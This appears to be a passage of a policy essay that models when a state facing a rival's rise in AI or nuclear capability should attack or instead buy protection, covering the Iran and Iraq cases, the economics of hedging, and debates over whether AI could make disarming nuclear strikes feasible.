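The war has also done serious harm. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. In late August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the war as draining US military stocks and political support while the nuclear question remained unresolved. *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that US analysts had concluded in July that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. By mid-November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was saying that more military action was unnecessary because economic pressure was hurting Iran enough.

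By November 2026, the second war had produced little evident delay in Iran's path to a bomb. A defender of the war could answer that delay was only part of its purpose. The White House says the war destroyed the arms industry that Iran used to shield its nuclear work, and a weaker shield would make future attacks easier.

### AI programmes as targets

Some parts of an AI programme, such as data centres and chip plants, resemble a reactor in that they stay in one place, are hard to hide, and are slow and expensive to replace. A state that lost them could train fewer new models and run fewer copies of its existing ones.

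Other parts are more like Iran's missing uranium or Iraq's scientists. Skilled people can move and take their methods with them. A trained model is a set of files, so unlike uranium, its owner can copy it to another site before an attack. An attack before a model has been trained could therefore cause a longer delay than one made afterwards, though a surviving model would still need chips to run on. Destroying a chip plant would take longer to have an effect, because the chips already delivered would keep working. It would also hurt every other country that bought from the plant, perhaps including the attacker.

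Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to another difference in their paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has observable infrastructure, while civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. They are writing about arms control, but an attacker would have the same difficulty. It could see a data centre without knowing whether the work it feared was happening there, and bombing the site could cut off service to many ordinary businesses. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that a state can also harden or conceal its AI facilities and make them more resilient, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed.

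Rapid progress in the field can make an attack either less or more valuable. Because equipment and methods improve quickly, a rival that has to rebuild may end up with something better than it lost. But if the attacker is close to finishing a comparable system, even a few months' delay could decide who finishes first, and would be worth far more than the formula implies.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

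Nuclear weapons do not always deter attacks. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear plant in 1991, when Israel already had the bomb. The missiles missed, and Israel did not respond with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state has good reason not to use its weapons over a limited raid if the attacker could retaliate with its own. But it might mistake the raid for the start of a disarming strike and launch its weapons before they could be destroyed. It might also retaliate more boldly with conventional forces, since few enemies would dare to invade it.

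Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can outweigh everything an attack would gain. The raid that costs 1 and has an even chance of stopping the rival permanently yields a net gain of 0.8. If the declining state's loss from nuclear retaliation would equal the value of the whole prize, which is 10, an 8 per cent chance of retaliation cancels that gain. Losing several cities would be far worse than losing the prize. If that loss is 100, a 0.8 per cent chance is enough. A raid that delays the rival by only eight periods has a net gain of about 0.025, which a one in 4,000 chance of the same loss would cancel.

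No government can estimate the probability of nuclear retaliation that finely. AI might change the calculation if it let the attacker destroy the rival's nuclear forces as well. But Fearon, also writing in the 2025 collection, doubts that even AGI would make such a strike reliable against a well-prepared opponent.

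## Comparing the cost of protection with the cost of attack

If a raid may delay a rival by only a few years and could bring nuclear retaliation, a declining state has good reason to calculate the cost of protecting itself instead. To add this option to Fearon's model, let k be the cost of a hedge, which the state pays once at the start, and let s be the share of the power shift that the hedge cancels.

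In the running example, the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop from 0.6 to 0.4. Attacking now is worth 4, and waiting without a hedge is worth at most 2.8. A hedge that cancels nine-tenths of the drop would leave the chance at 0.58. War in the next period would then be worth 3.8, so waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.42 before subtracting the cost of the hedge. The state should therefore pay up to 0.42 for the hedge rather than fight.

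### The threshold and the price ceiling

In general, the declining state prefers the hedge to war when:

k ≤ 1 − p + (1 − d)w − d(1 − s)D/(1 − d)

The terms 1 − p and (1 − d)w are the two advantages of waiting in Fearon's original test. The last term is the present value of the part of the shift that the hedge does not offset. Subtracting it leaves the most the state would give up for the hedge.

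| Share of the shift cancelled | Chance of winning next period | Value of waiting with a free hedge | Most the state would pay rather than fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 2.80 | No price is low enough |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 3.70 | No price is low enough |
| 2/3 | 0.53 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 4.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 4.42 | 0.42 |
| All | 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.60 |

A hedge that cancels less than two-thirds of this shift will not prevent the attack, even if it costs nothing. Cancelling exactly two-thirds leaves a drop of 0.067, the largest the declining state will tolerate. The hedge's cost matters only above that point, where cancelling each additional tenth of the shift is worth another 0.18.

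Governments usually buy protection as several separate measures, and one that looks useless alone may be worth buying with another. Suppose two measures each cancel 40 per cent of the shift, and neither would prevent an attack alone. If their effects add up, together they cancel 80 per cent, and the state should pay up to 0.24 for the pair. But if the second measure works only on the part of the shift that remains after the first, they cancel 64 per cent, which is slightly too little to prevent an attack.

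The threshold rises with the size of the shift. A hedge must cancel only a third of a drop of 0.1, but five-sixths of a drop of 0.4. The most a hedge can be worth does not rise in the same way. Even perfect protection is worth no more than 0.6, however large the shift, because it only restores the position the state would have had if power had not shifted.

The ceiling is only 0.42, even though fighting would cost the state 2, because the rival sets the terms in Fearon's model and so keeps most of what the two sides save by avoiding war. A state that had ruled out an attack would pay up to 1.62 for the same hedge (4.42 minus 2.8). At prices between 0.42 and 1.62, hedging is better than accepting the decline, but attacking is better than either. In that range, a cheaper design or a subsidy from an ally could prevent a war.

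These figures all compare the hedge with a war for the whole prize, but a hedge can more easily be the better choice when the alternative is a limited raid. In the earlier example, a technology would cost the state 3.6 in present value, and a raid with an even chance of stopping it permanently has a net value of 0.8. A hedge that cancelled only half of the loss would be worth 1.8 before its cost, so the state should prefer it if it costs less than 1. If the raid had an even chance of delaying the technology by only eight periods, its net value would be about 0.025. Even a hedge that cancelled a tenth of the loss would then be better at any cost up to about 0.33.

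### What a nuclear hedge has to preserve

A state that relies on nuclear weapons has to keep enough of them safe from a first strike that its retaliation would do more damage than its rival is willing to accept. It does not have to match the rival's growth.

Suppose that 100 of the state's warheads would survive a first strike today, and that the rival's new sensors would cut the number to 10. Suppose also that the rival would not risk an attack if it expected 20 or more to survive. A hedge that keeps the number at 40 cancels only a third of the fall, and the rival's forces may be far superior by every other measure. But the rival still cannot attack safely or credibly threaten to, so the hedge has cancelled almost the whole shift as far as this threat is concerned.

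The value of s therefore depends on how much more the rival could demand, and a count of weapons can be a poor guide to it. The count can also overstate the value of a programme. In this example, a costly programme that raised the number of surviving warheads from 10 to 18 would achieve very little. Real governments do not know exactly where a rival's limit lies, and some leaders might find the prospect of losing a single city unacceptable.

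One objection is that surviving warheads protect some things much better than others. A state can credibly threaten to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, but not a dispute over a fishing ground. A rival with superior conventional forces could leave the state's homeland alone and still win most of the smaller disputes.

In the running example, ignoring the cost of the hedge, waiting is as good as attacking if the state can expect to keep a third of the prize in every later period, since 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4. Nuclear protection would be enough if the state's territory and independence were more than a third of what was at stake, even if it lost every other dispute. If the quarrel were mainly about distant allies or trade routes, the state would need other kinds of protection as well.

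### When the bill never stops

The main argument against relying on protection is that a state may go to war to stop having to pay for it, as Powell argued about deterrence. Submarines need crews and repairs, and if a rival keeps improving its sensors, the state has to keep improving its decoys. Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations Among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) extends the argument to democracies. Even a democracy with no wish to exploit its neighbour could have a reason to attack a dictatorship, since conquest would let it stop paying for an army to keep the dictator out.

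In the running example, paying an amount c in every period costs 10c in present value. A total ceiling of 0.42 is therefore equivalent to 0.042 per period, or about 4 per cent of the prize, when the state bears the cost alone. A hedge can easily exceed that limit even if its first-year cost looks small.

The state may not have to bear the cost of upkeep alone. If upkeep made peace worth less than war, the state would fight, so the rival would have a reason to prevent war by conceding a little more in each period. The rival would have no such reason to repay a hedge the state had bought outright, because the state could not recover that money by fighting. If the rival's concessions cover the upkeep, the two can stay at peace until upkeep reaches 0.4 per period. At that level, protection would cost 4 in present value, equal to the two states' combined losses from a war.

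Between 0.042 and 0.4, peace depends on whether the rival will in effect pay for defences against itself. Its leaders might find that impossible to justify at home, or might suspect the state of exaggerating the cost, so a cautious government should plan on 0.042.

The upper limit is an instance of a rule from the chapter "Costly Peace" in Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012). Coe defines a costly peace as one in which states destroy value by means other than fighting, such as arming or imposing sanctions. Under the rule, the costs of peace are enough to cause war if and only if they exceed the costs of war, which include any spending that would have to continue after the war.

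Coe's rule corrects two errors in Fearon's original test. The test predicts some wars that a cheap hedge would prevent, and it misses wars that begin because both sides find peace too costly. In the latter wars, the two sides together may expect to be better off than if they had stayed at peace. Outsiders who raise the cost of war could then leave both sides worse off, unless they also lower the cost of peace.

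States can nevertheless stay at peace while arming permanently. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) modelled two states that repeatedly divide limited resources between military power and things they value for their own sake, and decide each time whether to attack. He found conditions that guarantee a peaceful equilibrium, in which neither state attacks and neither would gain by changing its strategy alone. Both states prefer the same peaceful outcome to all other peaceful ones. Each state has to arm enough to make an attack unprofitable for the other, but spend little enough that it prefers peace to a war that might end the rivalry. If no level of arms meets both conditions, the cost of arming can lead to war.

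These two requirements conflict, as Fearon (2018) explains in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. In his model, arms deter attack and can take territory, but they also influence how states settle other disputes, so each side is tempted to build more. The two can agree to limit their arms, but only as far as what Fearon calls the "war constraint" allows, because a state that cut its forces too far would invite attack. Armed peace lasts as long as each state values it, after paying for its arms, at least as much as attacking. But when one state spends more on deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it and attacking becomes more tempting. The other state then has to arm more, which makes attacking more tempting for it too, so the first state has to arm further.

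This feedback can raise the cost of an affordable hedge above the ceiling. Suppose the declining state adds upkeep of 0.04 per period, just under its ceiling of 0.042, and each side answers any increase by the other with an increase half as large. The rival adds 0.02, the declining state responds with 0.01, and the responses continue to shrink until the declining state is paying about 0.053 per period. It would have done better with a hedge that gave the rival no reason to respond, such as moving its existing missiles more often instead of building new ones.

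Military technology also affects how much a state must spend on protection. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue that states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and they need few arms to deter it. As the advantage moves towards offence, welfare in their model first falls and then partly recovers. A state that can make its forces hard to find may therefore lose less of its bargaining power and also spend less to keep the peace.

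The argument from upkeep is strongest when a state has one rival, can defeat it cheaply and expects no successor to appear. Many states have several rivals. A submarine fleet that deters three countries would cost almost as much after one of them was defeated, so a war would save little. Peace also brings benefits, such as trade, that partly offset its costs. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's (2023) model, war makes arming unnecessary once there is a winner, while a peaceful settlement requires both sides to keep arming and renegotiating but lets them continue trading, which war would prevent. In the running example, trade worth 0.05 per period to the declining state would exceed its upkeep of 0.042.

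Nuclear weapons weaken the argument further. If each side expected to lose as much in a war as the whole prize is worth, which is 10, their combined losses would be 20. They could spend the entire prize on protection forever and lose only 10.

### The cost of containing Iraq

Coe's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was far stronger than Iraq, but it expected to lose some of its advantage if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War it chose containment, which combined economic sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones, troops stationed nearby and occasional air strikes. Containment went further than a hedge because it used force and tried to slow the Iraqi programme directly. But like a hedge, it was an alternative to full-scale war that the United States had to pay for every year.

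In each period of Coe's model, the United States decides whether to contain Iraq, and then either attacks or offers a settlement. If Iraq accepts the offer, it chooses whether to work on nuclear weapons. The work may succeed before the United States can react, but containment lowers the chance of this. Coe makes four assumptions:

- Without containment, Iraq would rather wait for a bomb than fight before it had one.
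- The United States would rather fight than let Iraq pursue a bomb freely.
- Without containment, Iraq would cheat on any deal the United States was willing to offer.
- Containment makes success so unlikely that the United States has to give Iraq no more than Iraq could expect from a war.

Under these assumptions, the United States chooses containment if it costs the two countries less than a war, and attacks if containment costs more. Iraq's commitment problem is the same in both cases, so the choice depends only on the relative cost.

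Coe argues that the comparison shifted in favour of war during the 1990s. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis and became increasingly unpopular abroad. Iraq gave Russian, French and Chinese firms privileged access to its economy, which divided the UN Security Council and made the sanctions harder to enforce. Rising oil prices after 1999 made it more expensive to do without Iraqi oil. Iraq's army decayed while American forces improved, so a war looked cheaper. The United States had also hoped that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam Hussein, but by 1999 officials saw little chance of a successful coup. Coe thinks that the United States could still have contained Iraq on its own, but at an exorbitant cost. He argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the American public willing to accept a war that many officials already favoured.

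The estimates Coe cites do not establish whether containment cost more than war. The economist William Nordhaus predicted in 2002 that a war would cost between $100 billion and $2 trillion. Using only information available before the war, Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that war would cost between $100 billion and $870 billion, and containment between $300 billion and $700 billion. Neither study included the diplomatic and political costs, which Coe considers real but impossible to measure. The economist Alan Krueger dismissed such figures as "little more than educated guessing".

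Coe replies that the ranges are wide and overlap because experts really disagreed, so the decision depended on what the people in power believed. This is reasonable, but it makes his explanation hard to refute, because almost any war would fit it if the attacker's leaders thought peace had become too expensive. The timing of the invasion is more persuasive evidence. Iraq was already ambitious and secretive in the early 1990s, when inspectors caught it hiding parts of its weapons programmes, but the United States did not invade then. The costs of containment and war changed over the following decade.

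The case also shows how a state can misjudge protection that is working. Coe notes that Iraq had temporarily abandoned its unconventional weapons, partly to get sanctions lifted, and that its ability to restart a nuclear programme was steadily decaying. American officials knew what containment cost, but they believed the weapons work was continuing, so they didn't see how much containment had achieved.

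The war did not end the spending either. American troops stayed in Iraq until 2011 and returned in 2014. Coe's own definition of the cost of war includes money spent on dealing with the aftermath, so a government that leaves it out will understate that cost.

### Effective, affordable and ready in time

A government considering a hedge should first check whether it would be effective enough. In the running example, the hedge has to cancel more than two-thirds of the shift. If it cannot, a lower price from the shipyard will not help, and the government needs a better measure or an additional one.

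The state must also be able to afford the hedge for as long as the danger lasts. At 0.1 per period, five periods of protection cost 0.41 in present value, just under the ceiling of 0.42, and six cost 0.47. Such a hedge would suit a state that expected to catch up with its rival's technology within five periods. If the danger were permanent, the state could afford only five periods of protection and would then still face the shift. Leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to attack at the start.

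The hedge also has to be ready before the shift arrives. If it comes one period late, the state's chance of winning drops to 0.4 for one period and then recovers to 0.58. The rival can offer nothing during the gap without being attacked, because the state would rather wait for its hedge than fight then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.81 × 3.8 = 4.08, and the most the state would pay for the hedge falls from 0.42 to 0.08. If the same hedge comes two periods late, waiting is worth only 3.77, and the state would attack now even if the hedge were free. A submarine fleet that takes ten years to build will not prevent an attack over a shift expected in five, unless the state has other protection in the meantime.

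## Choosing protective measures that would still work against a more capable rival

A government that knows how much it can spend on protection still has to decide what to buy. Every way of protecting nuclear forces depends on something an enemy cannot yet do. Silos work as long as enemy missiles are too inaccurate to score a near-direct hit, and submarines work as long as enemy sensors cannot track them underwater. An increasingly capable rival may overcome one or more of these limits, and the government has to choose its protection before it knows which.

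### Comparing the measures

Some protective measures work only if they are already in use when an attack comes. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons during peacetime, where they are as easy to hit as any other fixed target. Most states with missile submarines keep only a fraction of them on patrol. A plan to disperse the trucks after a warning does not protect them from a surprise attack. A state that is short of time can therefore gain a good deal of protection by sending out more of the trucks and submarines it already owns.

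The lead times and costs below are rough comparisons, and they would differ from one country to another.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost | Visibility to the rival | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersal to more sites | Days to months with existing forces | Low to moderate | High while forces are moving | The rival finds every site, or attacks before the forces leave their bases |
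| Hardening of silos and bunkers | Years | High per site | High, since construction is hard to hide | More accurate weapons |
| Mobility | Days if the vehicles exist, years if not | Moderate, with constant upkeep | The rival can count vehicles but should not be able to follow them | Continuous tracking, or an attack on the garrison |
| Submarines | About a decade for new boats | Very high | The rival can count boats in port but cannot easily find them at sea | Better sensors, or loss of contact with commanders |
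| More warheads | Years, or less if spares exist | High | High, and easy to mistake for preparation to attack | Extra warheads on the same few launchers add no new targets |
| Decoys | Months to a few years | Low | High by design | The rival learns to tell real from false |
| Isolated command networks | Months to years | Moderate | Low | A disloyal insider, a compromised supplier, or physical attack on the links |
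| Unusual delivery systems | Years | High and uncertain | Low, and discovery could cause a crisis | An accident, theft or loss of control far from the owner's supervision |
| Faster or automated retaliation | Months to years | Low | Low unless announced | A false alarm or machine error starts a nuclear war by accident |

A protective measure can still work when the rival knows about it. For example, a state that relies on submarines to deter an attack needs its rival to know that they exist but not where they are. Visibility becomes a problem when it reveals a target or makes a defensive measure look like preparation for war.

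The command network needs early attention, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can send the order to launch them. Engineers can protect a network from hackers by air-gapping it, which means keeping it physically disconnected from all others. The United States has begun to modernise its nuclear command system, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) calls long overdue. But Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) reports that senior American officers have also called for nuclear and conventional command systems to work together seamlessly. Each new connection between the two makes isolation harder.

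### Why variety can beat numbers

Suppose a state has 200 launchers, and a surprise attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the loss of one launcher does not change the odds for the next, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. With 400 launchers it is about 2 per cent. An attack that is nearly perfect against any single launcher would therefore probably fail to destroy them all. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

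The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the launchers fail independently. A single shared failure could disable all of them, perhaps because the attacker has found a flaw in the guidance system or a way into the command network. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance that no launcher survives rises to 22 per cent with 200 launchers and 12 per cent with 400. Adding more launchers could never reduce it below 10 per cent.

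The state could instead build two types of launcher that have no weakness in common. Each type has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that disables all launchers of that type, but that failure would not disable the other type.

| Force | Chance that none survives if launchers fail independently | Chance with a 10% risk of shared failure in each type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 of one type | 13% | 22% |
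| 100 each of two types | 13% | 18% |
| 400 of one type | 2% | 12% |
| 200 each of two types | 2% | 5% |

With 400 launchers, splitting them between two types cuts the risk by more than half. Having two types also protects a state better if its rival improves. Suppose the chance of destroying each launcher rises from 0.99 to 0.999. A state with only one type would need about ten times as many launchers to restore its original odds. If the improvement works only against launchers on trucks, a state that also has launchers on submarines keeps much of its protection without building more.

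Variety costs more because each type of launcher needs its own factories, bases and trained crews. The amount of variety in a force is also easy to overstate. A submarine with sixteen missiles is one target, and trucks and submarines that receive their orders through the same transmitter share a weakness. A government comparing two forces should count the separate things an enemy would have to find or break.

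The number of launchers that survive also matters. An attack on 200 launchers at these odds would leave two on average, which might not be enough to deter a determined rival.

### What better AI would not make easy

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon explains why he doubts that AI would make a disarming strike reliable. He uses "AGI" for everything from current systems to machines far more intelligent than people, so his argument does not depend on a precise definition of the term.

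Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A rival that used AI to multiply its wealth would have a stronger army, but it still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed state.

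To escape retaliation, the rival would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. For a disarming strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended. If the plan had 5,000 independent steps and each worked 99.99 per cent of the time, the whole plan would work only about 61 per cent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker could not test them in a full strike beforehand.

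Fearon emphasizes this lack of testing. A computer can learn to run a national air traffic system because it can observe the system every day. But a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy trying to prevent it, and any simulation of it would depend on untested assumptions. Even if AI had made success likely, leaders would have trouble telling a good forecast from a misleading one.

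The defender can add to the attacker's uncertainty. If a commander chooses between options by flipping a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice from past behaviour. A truck crew could choose its route the same way. Decoys force the attacker to find the real weapons among many false ones. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A cyberattack might disable the command network for a while, but the defender could restore contact unless the attacker quickly destroyed the weapons as well.

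Fearon thinks a nearly perfect defence would be even harder to achieve, because missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with decoys, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons by other means. He suggests that a state facing an excellent missile shield could hide weapons in advance in the oceans or inside the rival's territory. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that any shield would end the danger of retaliation. Hiding weapons this way would still be a poor hedge, because weapons hidden abroad would be hard to guard and their discovery might start the war they were supposed to deter.

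Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines the attacker's most difficult task, combining readings from many sensors into one reliable picture, which engineers call sensor fusion. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that within a few decades it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Geist argues that new military computers have repeatedly fallen short of such predictions for reasons rooted in theoretical computer science.

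Lin gives two of these reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false information. The attacker needs a theory of what is trustworthy to decide which readings to ignore, and more readings of the same doubtful quality cannot supply it. The second is computational complexity. Many arrangements of trucks and submarines could have produced the same readings, and the work of ruling out the wrong ones can grow faster than any feasible increase in computing power, so the calculation may not finish in time to plan a strike.

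Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. The defender knows its own weapons and can test decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess what those decoys look like. Techniques that could find a submarine would also help its owner learn how to hide it. According to Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist calls systems built for such deception "fog-of-war machines". They might combine faked radio signals, misleading radar returns and objects designed to fool image-recognition software.

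Lin admires the book but has two reservations. Results about computational complexity usually describe the worst case, and many real situations may be much easier. Even when computing an exact answer would take too long, a computer can often find an approximate one quickly.

Neither reservation helps the attacker much. A defender that uses decoys and random movement deliberately makes the problem harder, and an approximate answer that locates half the submarines leaves the other half free to retaliate. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* makes a similar point, that the attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. Approximate answers would become more dangerous if the attacker also had missile defences good enough to stop the missiles launched by the surviving submarines.

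### Cheaper than the means of beating it

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed judging missile defences by whether adding to the defence costs less than adding the weapons needed to beat it. If a defence fails this test, the other side can cancel each improvement for less than it cost, so the spending makes nobody safer.

A state should compare the cost of a hedge with the rival's cheapest way of defeating it, which may have little to do with firing more missiles. Suppose a convincing decoy truck costs $50,000 and the rival has to use a $1 million missile to be sure of destroying it. Each decoy then costs the rival twenty times what the state paid. But the whole stock may be worthless if the rival can identify every decoy with one software update.

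Missile defence has usually failed Nitze's test. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, illustrates this with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, a state can preserve its ability to retaliate by building more missiles. He warns that a large lead in AI could reverse the ratio. If computers did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading state's interceptors might cost $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

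Pimpale's figures suggest that AI would have to do more than automate office work. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would bring the cost of an interceptor down to $1 million, the same as a missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. The two rocket companies whose accounts he uses spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on production, so even if research and administration became free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, including materials and physical work, though he argues plausibly that much of the price of specialised components also reflects engineering and testing.

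### If one lead defeats several systems at once

Buying a variety of systems assumes that a rival would need a separate breakthrough to defeat each one. A large enough lead in AI might produce all of those breakthroughs together. Pimpale describes a large group of radar satellites that could find missile trucks on land and, in certain conditions, detect the surface wakes of moving submarines. Cheaper, more accurate missiles could destroy silos, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space could stop the defender's few surviving missiles. Trucks, submarines and silos, which have little in common today, would then all be vulnerable to the same advantage in research and production.

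Something like this may have happened in the 1980s, when Soviet missile submarines and silos were both becoming vulnerable, for different technical reasons. Pimpale writes that the United States could then detect and track almost all of the submarines. A secret study in 1983 concluded that, on generous assumptions, a new American missile might also destroy all 1,398 silos. The United States still did not attack, which is consistent with Fearon's view that leaders would distrust such calculations.

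The effect on the earlier example depends on how much of the risk the two types share. Suppose that half of each type's 10 per cent risk comes from a single advance that would defeat both. The chance that none of the 400 launchers survives then rises from 5 to about 8 per cent. If all of the risk comes from such an advance, the chance is 12 per cent, the same as with 400 identical launchers, and the state would have paid more for two types without becoming any safer.

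Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI, claims that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Lawfare reports his claim but is unsure that arsenals would be so vulnerable. The broader objection, that a more capable rival might defeat protective measures, is harder to answer because the most dangerous capability may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

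Fearon replies by working through such hypotheticals. If AI could break into a nuclear command network, the state could air-gap the network. If AI could then brainwash the people who run the network, he admits he would not know what to do, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would still be among the world's five most serious problems. If an opponent in the argument may invent any capability consistent with the laws of physics, no hedge can be good enough. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Even racing to acquire the technology first would make little sense, since nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

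This argument is persuasive against threats that have no stated limits. Such threats give a government no reason to prefer submarines to trucks, or to prefer either one to an attack. The argument is less persuasive against Pimpale, who names particular technologies and says what each would do. Those claims have to be examined one at a time, and several have gaps. Laser sensors on satellites could detect even a stationary submarine, but only in clear weather and within about 200 metres of the surface. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, so the attacker would also need a fleet of underwater drones to follow them.

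He argues more convincingly that a rival with better AI could find ways around the defender's tunnels and decoys faster than the defender could think of new ones. Fearon and Geist show that hiding is likely to remain easier than finding when the two sides have similar technology. Their work is less reassuring for a state several years behind, and whether such a state would have enough time depends on the pace of AI progress.

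Under this kind of uncertainty, a state would be sensible to buy several systems, each vulnerable to a different advance, and keep some spare capacity to respond to surprises. For example, it might design more types of decoy than it builds, or keep a production line open after filling its first order. It would pay for some equipment it never used, but would lose less time if one of its assumptions was wrong.

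### Protecting more than nuclear forces

A state could keep every warhead safe and still lose the laboratories, power supplies and companies on which its future strength depends. The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published through the research organisation RAND in April 2026, draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry but applies them to the whole AI sector. The United States would counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and also make its own AI sector resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

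Resilience would suit a state that does not know whether it will rise or decline relative to its rival. It discourages a frightened rival from attacking if the United States stays ahead in AI, and it helps the United States survive the shift in power if it falls behind.

Besides hardening and concealing its AI facilities, a state can intercept attacks or keep duplicates, some in allied countries, as Karl Mueller suggested in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Unlike a threat to retaliate, these measures can work even if the attacker doubts what the state says it will do later. However, the state has to pay for them in advance, and duplicating facilities and tightening security could slow its progress in AI.

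Mueller also warns that an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected. This makes an AI sector harder to protect than a nuclear force, because a few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an enemy, while a country's data centres need more than a few power stations to keep running. If the sector needs five things, such as chips, electricity and skilled staff, and each has a 0.9 chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all five survive is only 59 per cent. An independent backup for each would raise that to 95 per cent, but backing up only the chips would raise it to just 65 per cent.

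Even a small chance of success can justify an attack that takes almost no resources, and Mueller notes that some attacks on AI targets would need very little investment. Better defences may therefore not deter a rival from trying to hack a laboratory every day, but they can still limit what the rival achieves.

According to an unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the Rideout strategy would also create an agency to speed up the response to new AI weapons and an intelligence centre to watch for them. The reviewer doubts that the whole programme would be as cheap as its supporters claim, because it would take engineers and computing power from a competitive industry. The reviewer also objects that riding out the transition might only postpone defeat if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

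The point about cost seems the more useful of the two because a government can check it against actual budgets. Resilience may also bring benefits that reduce its net cost. For example, a backup power supply is useful in a storm as well as a war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for treating resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive AI strategy. The possibility of very rapid self-improvement is a serious reason to hold some resources in reserve, but a government can't tell from it which measure would be better to buy.

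### When protection provokes

A hedge can frighten the rival it is meant to guard against. The steps one state takes to make itself safer can make others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Strategists call this the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis discussed in a classic 1978 article. New warheads may be intended to survive an attack, but the rival has to consider that the state could use them to start one.

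Some protective measures threaten a rival much less than others. A decoy or a deeper bunker cannot destroy anything in the rival's territory. Missile defences are more worrying than they sound, because a state may be more willing to strike first if it can stop the rival's weakened retaliation. When two measures offer similar protection, the state should prefer the one that adds less to its ability to attack, because it gives the rival less reason to respond.

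Even passive measures can look aggressive. *Analytical Evaluation Report* suggests that Chinese leaders might see the hardening of American AI facilities as preparation for a bid for technological dominance. A state that hides its data centres to protect them would also make it harder for others to check what it was doing there. The logic of protection can even extend to destroying an adversary's weapons before it can use them, as Mueller notes, but a state that did this would be making a preventive attack of its own.

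Fearon accepts part of this concern. He thinks states could restore their ability to retaliate if AI weakened it, but warns that the resulting arms race might be dangerous as well as expensive. He considers a deliberate disarming strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

The period before a hedge is ready may be the most dangerous. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Americans finished deploying the missiles. In reality, the technology improved gradually enough for each side to adapt.

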